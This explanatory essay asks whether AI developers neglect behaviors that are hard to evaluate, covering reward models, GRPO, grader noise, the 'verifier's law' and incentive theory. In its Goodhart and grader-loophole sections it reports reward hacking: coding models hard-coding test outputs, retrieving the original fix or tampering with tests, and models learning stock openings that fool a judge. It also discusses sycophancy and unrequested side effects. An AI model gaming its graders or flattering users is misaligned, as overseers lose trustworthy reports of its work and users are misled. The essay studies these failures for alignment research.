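# Does Ease of Evaluation Decide Which AI Behaviors Get Aligned?

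## From noticing a behavior to training it

Companies that build AI models shape a model's behavior largely by scoring its outputs and training it on the scores. Code that a chatbot writes is easy to score because a computer can run it against a set of tests in seconds. Flattery is harder to score because someone has to decide where encouragement ends and flattery begins, and two careful readers may disagree. A developer could therefore end up with a model that writes excellent code but also praises bad business plans. The question is whether developers generally leave hard-to-score behaviors out of their alignment work, give them less of it, or just reach them later.

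Aligning a behavior here means deliberately training a model to behave as its developer intends in that respect. An evaluation is a repeatable procedure that turns the model's behavior into a score or verdict, and the grader is the program, person or other model that assigns it. A behavior is hard to evaluate if a reliable verdict on it is slow or expensive to get, disputed, or unavailable.

Many people suspect that models improve faster at tasks that are easier to score. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a model may improve rapidly where success is easier to measure, as in coding or math, and stay unreliable in tasks that need social judgment. This fits the suspicion but doesn't establish that ease of measurement is the cause. Coding may also get more attention because customers pay for it.

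### Post-training in outline

A language model first learns from a vast quantity of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. The training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own process (sycophancy means flattery and undue agreement). The model first trains on a broad set of example answers that people or existing models wrote. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, graders rate the answer, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

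When a program can check an answer, for example by running software tests, the rating is called a verifiable reward. No such program exists for most conversation, so developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model usually gives each answer a score r, fitted so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if one score is much higher, that answer is almost certain to be preferred. Once trained, the reward model can rate far more answers than people could read.

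Developers combine several such signals. OpenAI's list includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and popular with users, and it names the weighting of the signals as one of the things that shape the final behavior. In the simplest version the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

If none of the r terms measures flattery, a flattering answer and a candid one that are otherwise equal get the same R, so nothing in this stage pushes the model towards candor. Training on other things may still accidentally make the model more or less flattering.

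### Five steps before release

It takes roughly five steps for a developer to get firm control of a behavior after it first appears. Someone notices the behavior, defines what the model should do instead, builds an evaluation, uses it in training, and lets a bad result block a launch. The order can vary, since a developer can train on hand-written examples before any evaluation exists. But if the behavior is hard to evaluate, work on it can stop at any of these steps.

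Users notice at once when code crashes. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post by Chan for the research organization GovAI, points out that a user may never realize a chatbot has manipulated them. Other failures appear only in very long conversations or in rare situations that no tester thought of. People can notice a problem without formally measuring it, though. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off, while the company's metrics looked good.

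**Defining.** A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI has had one since 2024. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the spec's writers want each rule to be clear enough that a reader could answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader would recognize as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Be honest" does not meet this standard. The standard nearly requires that a rule be gradable, which puts behaviors at a disadvantage when people disagree about how to judge them. The writers also aim only about zero to three months ahead of what current models do, so a behavior that nobody yet knows how to train is less likely to be included. Chan worries that if outsiders expect proof that models follow the spec, developers may word the difficult behaviors vaguely or omit them.

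Commitments can still make it into a spec even when they are hard to measure. OpenAI's spec, for example, includes promises about the company's intentions, such as not optimizing answers for revenue, which a test of the model's answers could not measure directly.

To build an evaluation for the text-only parts of the Model Spec, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, picked out 225 clauses and assembled 596 test prompts, each with a short rubric stating the criterion for that case. A grader model reads the spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the later GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. To check the rubrics, the researchers had people label sample answers as compliant or not, then looked for rubrics that led to different verdicts.

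That check works poorly for hard behaviors because it assumes that people can agree on the labels. The suite's coverage is also thin. It has fewer than three prompts per clause and does not yet include images or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through tools over many steps). OpenAI uses separate internal tests for those. Chan finds a similar gap in the published test report for the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, which discusses avoiding destructive actions on data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

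Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed et al. (2026) automated the whole procedure and audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 stated behaviors. They found consistency gaps of up to 20% even with each provider's own model as the judge. It has therefore become fairly easy to produce a test for a written rule, but for hard behaviors it matters more whether the test's verdicts can be trusted.

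An evaluation that works well once per release can be useless as a training signal. A panel of clinicians could read 500 conversations before a launch, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model produces during training. AI labs also focus on some evaluations more than others. According to Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on post-training, they work to raise their scores on about 50 prioritized evaluations. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, inform decisions ranging from the mix of training data to which version to release. If a change to the training data makes a model better at math and slightly more manipulative, and only math is among the 50, the lab will probably adopt the change. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the ability to quantify risks "guides research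 direction and prioritization."

Being hard to grade is only one reason a behavior goes untrained. OpenAI also mentions that training lags behind updates to the spec, that no training process can cover every situation, and that different behaviors need different techniques. Lambert notes that labs still use human comparisons for what benchmarks cannot measure.

In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to treat such behavior as grounds for blocking a release, using proxy measurements or qualitative signals if necessary. That promise, if kept, is a direct exception to the idea that only measured behaviors count.

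OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes measurability an explicit condition for the thresholds that can stop a launch. A capability qualifies only if its risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities qualified. OpenAI put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards on a list of "Research Categories," for areas that either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or pose no direct risk by themselves. It committed to developing evaluations for that list, which looks much more like delay than abandonment. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, but its stated reason was that the risks did not meet the definition of severe harm, so persuasion is a poor example of a risk neglected because it is hard to measure.

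The thresholds still matter. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that an upcoming model might meet the most serious threshold for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for moving the block earlier, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under a list of blocking tests, a behavior without a test cannot stop anything. A strict version of the September proposal would reverse that, because a developer would have to argue that its model is safe and account for the behaviors it cannot measure.

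### Exclusion, smaller share or delay

The claim that hard-to-evaluate behaviors lose out comes in three strengths, and they call for different evidence.

Exclusion means that unmeasured behaviors get no alignment work at all. To confirm it, one would have to list the behaviors a developer knows and cares about, then show that the developer has done no alignment work on those it cannot evaluate. A clear case of a developer deliberately training a behavior without a reliable evaluation refutes exclusion as a general rule.

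The claim that hard-to-evaluate behaviors get a smaller share of the work is more plausible but much harder to test. Testing it requires figures for staff time, computing power and training data per behavior, which companies rarely publish. Even with those figures, one would have to compare behaviors of similar importance and commercial value. Otherwise, work that coding gets because it is popular would be wrongly attributed to its being easy to evaluate. Effort is also an imperfect measure, since a hard-to-evaluate behavior may take more money than an easy one and still turn out worse. The claim would fail if, among comparable behaviors, the hard ones got as much work as the easy ones.

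The delay claim predicts a longer gap between noticing and training for behaviors that are hard to evaluate, with training starting soon after a usable evaluation appears. Similar gaps for easy and hard behaviors would count against it, and so would training that regularly came before evaluation. The spec tests fit the claim loosely. OpenAI published its first spec in 2024, a first set of test prompts in 2025 and the full suite in March 2026, although narrower safety tests existed all along. On any given day a delayed behavior looks the same as an excluded one, so a snapshot of what developers have not yet done will make exclusion seem more common than it is.

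All three versions also have a reverse causation problem. Developers build evaluations for behaviors they already want to improve, so we would expect a strong correlation between having a test and getting trained whether measurement drives the training or concern about the behavior drives both the test and the training.

### Neglect is not Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people optimize it. This differs from the neglect of what nobody measures, though people often confuse the two. Lambert describes coding models that, when they must make failing software tests pass, write the expected test outputs straight into the code, and one open model that, in 24% of its attempts on a popular benchmark, searched the project's history for the later change that fixed the bug. These are examples of Goodhart's law because the behavior is measured, but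 the score rises and no longer shows skill at repair. An example of neglect would be the same model deleting files without asking because no score ever depended on asking.

A neglected behavior needs a new measure, while a problem caused by Goodhart's law needs a better measure or less weight on the current one. Hastily scoring a neglected behavior can replace the first problem with the second.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

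Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Behavior evaluations, which many researchers call propensity evaluations, test what it tends to do when several courses are open to it. The difference shows up in the arithmetic. A common capability score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n recorded attempts at a task, c of them successful, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

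where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in ten attempts gives a pass@5 of 50%, and it is fair to credit the model with it, because the point is to find out what lies within reach. OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities go further in this direction, using versions of a model that hardly ever refuse, with the best tools available.

A behavior evaluation averages a grader's verdicts over a set of situations. If a model flatters the user in one conversation out of ten, its rate is 10%, and the test allows no retries. The rate depends heavily on which ten conversations the tester picked, and there is usually no answer key. A good capability score is also weak evidence of a model's tendencies. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag et al. (2026) found that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools even though they lacked the capability to carry out such actions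 unaided. Sehwag et al. want tests of tendencies to become a condition of deployment.

### The case for publishing behavior scores

Some AI safety researchers argue that publicly measuring a behavior is among the best ways to change it. They expect capabilities to keep growing whatever outsiders do, because developers have strong commercial reasons to improve them and to build the tests needed to do so. Behaviors, they argue, are easier to influence. Developers have conflicting incentives about flattery, for example, and a public ranking adds a reason to reduce it, because no company wants to top a list of the most sycophantic models. Measuring a behavior also lets engineers check whether a fix worked.

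The second half of the argument is that outside researchers should concentrate on behaviors that developers are unlikely to test themselves. A developer has little reason to publish a score that reveals a conflict between its own interests and its users', such as between time spent in the app and well-being. A model's tendency to seek power may matter later, but it doesn't affect this year's revenue, so developers have little financial incentive to measure it now.

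The incentive argument seems right as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on a link between the score and some harm that customers recognize. A bad ranking otherwise does a company little harm, but a ranking that customers care about becomes a target, which again raises the problem of Goodhart's law. Developers are also less reluctant than the argument suggests. OpenAI, for example, published the spec scores of its own models, including the weak ones. Outside tests would also help address reverse causation, because the developer does not choose when the tests appear. If a behavior improved soon after an outsider began to score it, and comparable behaviors without a score did not, that would be decent evidence that measurement caused the improvement.

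## What makes a behavior cheap or costly to grade

The resources needed to grade a behavior vary widely, whether the grader works inside or outside a company. One grade can take a fraction of a second of computer time, while another requires following patients for years.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argued that ease of checking largely determines what AI learns. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Ease of verification comes down to five properties:

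1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A grader can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The grader can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Most benchmarks lack the fifth property, but averaging pass/fail results over many examples produces a continuous score. People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key.

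Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weak support, because researchers pick benchmarks partly for being easy to score, and the comparison leaves out tasks that never became benchmarks. The proposed mechanism is more convincing. When verdicts are quick, plentiful and accurate, a developer can make many informative training updates. Wei was writing about capabilities, but developers use the same training procedure to shape behaviors such as candor, so the mechanism should apply there too.

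### Four tasks compared

| Task | Agreed standard | Speed | Scale | Noise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Yes, given a correct formal statement | Seconds to hours | Easy | Almost none | Pass or fail |
| Software fix | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | Easy | Some, since tests miss cases | Share of tests passed |
| Medical advice | Partly | Months or years for outcomes | Limited by doctors' time | High | Possible, but experts differ |
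| Honesty about uncertainty | Yes, where answers are known | Fast with an answer key | Easy with an answer key | High for any single answer | Yes, over many answers |

For software, an automatic grader often comes from a project's own history. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that takes a change programmers merged into a real project and splits it into the fix and its tests. The pipeline restores the broken code and accepts the tests only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. A computer can then grade any number of attempts. The tests still capture only part of what people wanted. Some task descriptions pointed to private Slack discussions that the model could not read, and some tests expected the original programmer's typos in the output.

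Medical advice is much harder to grade. A patient's recovery depends on many things besides the advice, and the developer usually doesn't find out whether the patient recovered. Doctors can grade the text of an answer instead, but their time is expensive and they disagree about borderline cases. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that training in medicine relies on rubrics and model judges, where the criteria themselves may be wrong. Medical exam questions with known answers are easy to grade, but a model could master them and still give poor advice on whether a worried user should go to hospital.

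Honesty about uncertainty is easy to grade in some ways and hard in others. A model that gives an answer with 70% confidence can be honest even if the answer is wrong, so the grader has to collect many such answers and check whether about 70% of them are right. With 100 answers, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which is barely precise enough to distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. A scoring rule can instead grade each answer separately, so that the reward is highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly, but any single reward is then very noisy. Both methods need known answers, which graders don't have for questions such as whether a user's business will succeed.

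### Computer-checked proofs

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and people and models write such proofs in languages such as Lean.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He and Claude, the company's model, had produced about 17 million lines of code. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker took about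 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the fastest took under four minutes on 64. Both are slower than Wei's standard of a few seconds, but still remarkably quick for checking a proof of one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. Rubinstein is also preparing a human-readable account, but its 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

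Grading was easy largely because of work people had done earlier. Mathlib already contained a two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had carefully vetted. The checking software had also needed work. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that a spike of bugs in Lean's checkers earlier in the year led people to build a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability.

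For a less standard theorem, the hardest part is checking that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

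A committee of five experts ran into the same issue with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a bit too weak, and the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

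AI's success in mathematics roughly fits the verifier's law. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and more than half had no Lean code. Models can therefore produce new mathematics that no program has checked, perhaps because they learned the skill on problems that a program could check.

### How the grader sets the learning signal

Reinforcement learning turns verdicts into changes in the model by comparing attempts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and the grader gives each one a reward r. The advantage of attempt i is

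Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model tries a coding problem eight times and succeeds twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

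If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups, which wastes most of the computing power. In the practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises anyone whose reward is stuck at zero to check the variation within groups first. Partial credit can help because it separates attempts that would otherwise tie.

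Ties also occur when the grader ignores a behavior the model is capable of. If two of eight otherwise equal answers are candid and the score doesn't account for flattery, all eight advantages are zero.

### Random and systematic errors

A grader that does measure candor will still make mistakes. Suppose it is right with probability p and errs at random. It passes a good answer with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so the average gap between them is 2p − 1. Each verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n verdicts divides the variance by n. The number of samples needed to detect the gap with a given confidence therefore grows as

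p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.9 this is 0.09 / 0.64, or about 0.14. For p = 0.6 it is 0.24 / 0.04, or 6, which means about 43 times as many samples. At p = 0.5 the grader does no better than chance, and no number of samples is enough.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that the same gap determines whether GRPO training improves a model, at least in a simplified mathematical setting. They define J as the share of good answers the grader passes minus the share of bad answers it passes, which equals 2p − 1 here. If J is positive, the trained model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader, but more slowly. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, training makes it worse.

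Real training runs can tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.02% on a set of math problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. In the coding runs of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test reward fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when the rates of false passes and false failures both rose from 5% to 30%. Those were single runs, and a Llama model in another study collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. The runs that noise harmed little probably had far more samples than they needed, a surplus that a developer who pays clinicians for every verdict doesn't have.

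Averaging more samples doesn't remove a grader's systematic errors. If a grader adds a bonus to every flattering answer, the average of a million scores still contains the bonus, and a model trained on those scores learns to flatter.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed how different checker errors affect training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, the model's accuracy was 85.6%. They then made the checker also accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly," the model learned to open with it, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python," the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Such a collapse can happen even if false passes are very rare at the start. Wrongly failing correct answers in a particular format only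 slowed training, because the model learned to avoid that format.

Natural graders have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run against a model judge that tended to approve stock openings. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". Adding more judges helps only to a limited extent, since nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. Graders can also get worse as the model improves. One grader caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The error rate a developer measures before training may therefore be a poor guide to the errors that matter later.

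### Where the difficulty comes from

The simplest reason a behavior is hard to grade is that its results take a long time to appear. In Wei's example, anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A developer can instead use an early sign, such as a doctor's approval, and hope that it predicts the outcome.

Disputed standards are harder to resolve because more data does not settle them. If half of the raters call an answer tactful and half call it flattering, hiring more raters only measures the disagreement more precisely. The developer can write a rule to decide such cases, but the evaluation then measures compliance with that rule, and people who disagree with it will also dispute the score.

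In other cases a right answer exists but few people can recognize it. The Yang–Mills committee is an extreme example, and rare diseases are a milder one. The Qwen Team think expert review reflects what people want and is hard to game, but they don't think it can produce as many judgments as training needs.

Rare behaviors take many conversations to measure, even when each instance is easy to recognize. If a model encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Nearly every group of eight attempts will also get eight identical verdicts, from which the model learns nothing. Testers can provoke the failure, but provoked conversations may differ from those in which it occurs naturally.

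Finally, some effects are spread so thinly over many people that no single conversation reveals them. Suppose a chatbot shifts support for a policy from 50% to 51% among its users. A grader might find nothing wrong with any of the transcripts, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the shift.

Developers can pay for experts' time and large numbers of simulated conversations, so behaviors that are hard to grade for those reasons seem more likely to be delayed, or to get a smaller share of the work, than to be excluded. But spending more does not settle a disputed standard, and it can speed up a verdict on a five-year outcome only by replacing the outcome with a proxy. If developers exclude some behaviors altogether, the most likely candidates are those with disputed standards or outcomes that take years to appear.

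### Checking is not always easier than producing

Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, and people often cite this as a reason for optimism about training AI. But Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The Qwen Team argue that now that coding agents easily produce complicated programs, verifying those programs reliably has become the harder problem.

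These exceptions barely weaken the verifier's law, because none of its five properties compares the work of checking with the work of producing. A computer can check the sum of two 900-digit numbers almost instantly, so the task is excellent for training even though checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. The important factor is the effort needed to reach a reliable verdict. The exceptions do show that this effort can rise as models improve, since longer and more complicated work is harder to check.

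Some AI safety researchers answer that a checker can send back work that is too hard to verify and ask for a clearer version. They also observe that once someone points out a security flaw in a program, others can usually confirm it quickly. Both are good reasons to use AI models to help with grading. But confirming one flaw is much easier than confirming that none remain, and many behaviors developers care about consist of not doing something.

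### Loopholes in program graders

Even graders that are easy to run need continuing maintenance. The Qwen Team found coding models retrieving the original fix or tampering with the tests. When the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the model's actions, the share of tasks solved by this cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Side effects are a subtler problem, because the model can do the task correctly and also change something it wasn't asked to change. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the program graders of two benchmarks for AI agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items in business software. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to introduce a mistake, then inspected the resulting data independently of the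 grader.

The graders caught missing or wrong work more reliably than unrequested changes. AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93; the other nine had only harmless omissions. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from three coworkers who owe money for a dinner. A run that sent one of them a second request passed because the tests matched requests to coworkers without counting them. Similar duplicates passed in all six tasks built from two templates. In WorkArena, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field passed when the grader checked once after submission. Checking after every field caught many of the extra entries but still missed text and reference fields that the agent filled in last.

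At least three published training methods use the payment task, and their reward formulas would give the duplicate the same full score as the correct run. Training would neither discourage nor encourage the extra request, so this is a case of neglect even though a program can grade the task with almost no effort. But Abrich trained no model and wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts don't measure how often agents make such mistakes or how often graders miss them.

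The AppWorld repair only required adding one check per template to count the new records. These checks rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. The side effect had always been easy to grade, but nobody had written a check for it.

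## What incentive theory predicts for unmeasured work

Unscored behavior, like the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld, closely resembles the work an employer can't measure in a job that pays for other work by results. The standard economic treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

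### The multitask model

An agent does work for a principal. The agent puts effort t₁ into a task that the principal can measure, perhaps with some error, and effort t₂ into a task that the principal can't measure at all. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a commission α on measured performance. The agent adds effort to each task until the burden of the next unit equals its reward.

The effect of the commission on the unmeasured task depends on how the two tasks interact. As an illustration, with a simpler cost function than the general one in the paper, let the agent's net cost of effort be

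C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂ − v·t₂

where v is the satisfaction the agent gets from a unit of unmeasured work. The number k lies between −1 and 1 and describes how much work on one task adds to the strain of the other. The agent sets the marginal cost of t₁ equal to α and that of t₂ equal to zero. If the agent does some of both, this gives

t₂ = (v − kα) / (1 − k²)

When k is positive, both tasks draw on the same energy, so a higher commission reduces effort on the unmeasured one. With v = 1 and k = 0.5, unmeasured effort is 1 at a commission of 0.5, falls to 0.67 at a commission of 1, and reaches zero at 2. When k is zero, work on one task doesn't affect how hard the other is, and unmeasured effort stays at v however high the commission goes. When k is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, as teaching grammar may help with teaching essay writing, so a higher commission increases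 effort on both.

Many of the paper's results concern a harsher case, in which how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on total hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still puts in some hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. Any commission on the measured task, however small, reduces unmeasured effort to zero, because the worker can earn more by moving hours to the measured task and finds them no more burdensome there.

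### Why weak incentives can be best

A principal who understands this will often limit rewards for work that can be measured. Someone renovating a house can easily check whether the builder finished on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

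In less extreme cases some commission is worthwhile. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the principal of another unit of measured and unmeasured work, r the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² the noise in the measurement. With the cost function above, their formula for the best commission becomes

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Suppose B₁ = 2, B₂ = 1, k = 0.5, v = 1 and the measurement is perfect. A principal who considered only the measured task would pay a commission of 2, its full value, and unmeasured effort would be zero. The best commission is lower, at 1.5. It reduces measured effort from 2 to 1.33 but raises unmeasured effort to 0.33.

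Some evidence suggests that businesses behave this way. At the time of the paper, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and will look after it despite a strong incentive to increase sales, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. These examples are suggestive at best, because they came from a search for cases the paper's theory could explain.

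They also describe two alternatives to weak rewards. An employer can forbid competing activities, which is often easier than monitoring them. An employer can also give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and give someone else the rest.

All three remedies have rough equivalents in AI development. A developer can train less hard on the measured score, for example by stopping early or penalizing a model for drifting far from its starting point. It can withhold a coding model's permission to delete files instead of scoring the model on whether it deletes them. And it can give hard-to-evaluate behaviors to a separate team whose budget doesn't depend on benchmark results. The last remedy probably works less well than for human jobs, because that team's work has to end up in the same model as the work of the team training for benchmarks.

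### A smaller share or nothing at all

Another illustration shows the difference between getting a smaller share of the work and getting none. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide among behaviors, and eᵢ units spent on behavior i are worth wᵢ√eᵢ to the developer. The square root means each extra unit adds less value than the one before. At the best split, an extra unit is worth the same on every behavior, so wᵢ / (2√eᵢ) is equal for all behaviors and eᵢ is proportional to wᵢ².

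| Weights on the two behaviors | Effort on the first | Effort on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 and 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 and 0.5 | 97 | 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 100 | 0 |

Squaring the weights turns moderate differences between them into large differences in effort. But the second behavior still gets some effort unless its weight is exactly zero, because under a square root the first small amount of effort on a neglected behavior is extremely productive.

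With other curves, a behavior can receive no effort even though its weight is positive. If effort is worth wᵢ·ln(1 + eᵢ/100), the first unit on a behavior with weight 1 adds about 0.01, while even the hundredth unit on a behavior with weight 3 adds about 0.015. All the effort then goes to the behavior with weight 3. This outcome is more likely if the developer has to build an evaluation before training can begin. A developer can therefore neglect a behavior it cares about because the first steps take a lot of work or achieve little.

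### When the agent is a model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the model, instead of the developer, as the agent dividing up effort, with the developer as the principal. They assume a trained model behaves as if it gave a measured dimension of quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one the weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the dimension's value to the developer, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the extent to which the score, rather than values the model has absorbed, drives its behavior.

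In one example, two behaviors are equally important (w = 2 for each), but the score covers only one of them (r = 4). If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 3 and 1, and under the square-root rule the model splits its effort 90 to 10 instead of 50 to 50. The developer loses about 11% of the value it could have had. At λ = 1, the unmeasured behavior gets no effort, and the loss is 29%.

Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more than their ideal effort and usually get less. They get zero only if the first bit of effort has a limited return, as with the logarithm above. The shortfall is also smaller when the same effort serves both measured and unmeasured dimensions. The theory therefore predicts reduced effort in general and no effort only as a special case. It fits AI training imperfectly in one respect, because a model has already learned a great deal before post-training.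 A behavior that gets no attention in post-training may stay as it was, or change because of training on something else.

Wang and Huang's more dramatic claim, that evaluation misses almost everything a model with many tools can do, seems overstated. They argue that if every pair of tools can interact in its own way, 10 tools give 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs) and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluation budgets grow more slowly, so the fraction covered tends towards zero. But one check that a model never deletes files without asking can cover thousands of tool combinations. They answer that a grader which returns a single number can control only one dimension. However, the reward in their own model also reduces to a single weighted sum, and it influences every dimension with a positive weight.

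### Noise is a reason to give less weight

Even an evaluator who wants the best for society should put less weight on behaviors that are hard to measure precisely. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the multitask model to a benchmark designer and an AI lab that dislikes risk. For a single benchmark item, the best weight is

v* = xw / (x + rs)

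where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the lab can improve on it, r is the lab's aversion to risk, and s is the noise in the result. With x, w and r all equal to 1, the best weight is 0.91 when the noise is 0.1, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.1 when it is 9. The weight shrinks but never quite reaches zero. Some of the lower priority of hard-to-evaluate behaviors may therefore be sensible, given the measurements available, although better measurement would still be an improvement.

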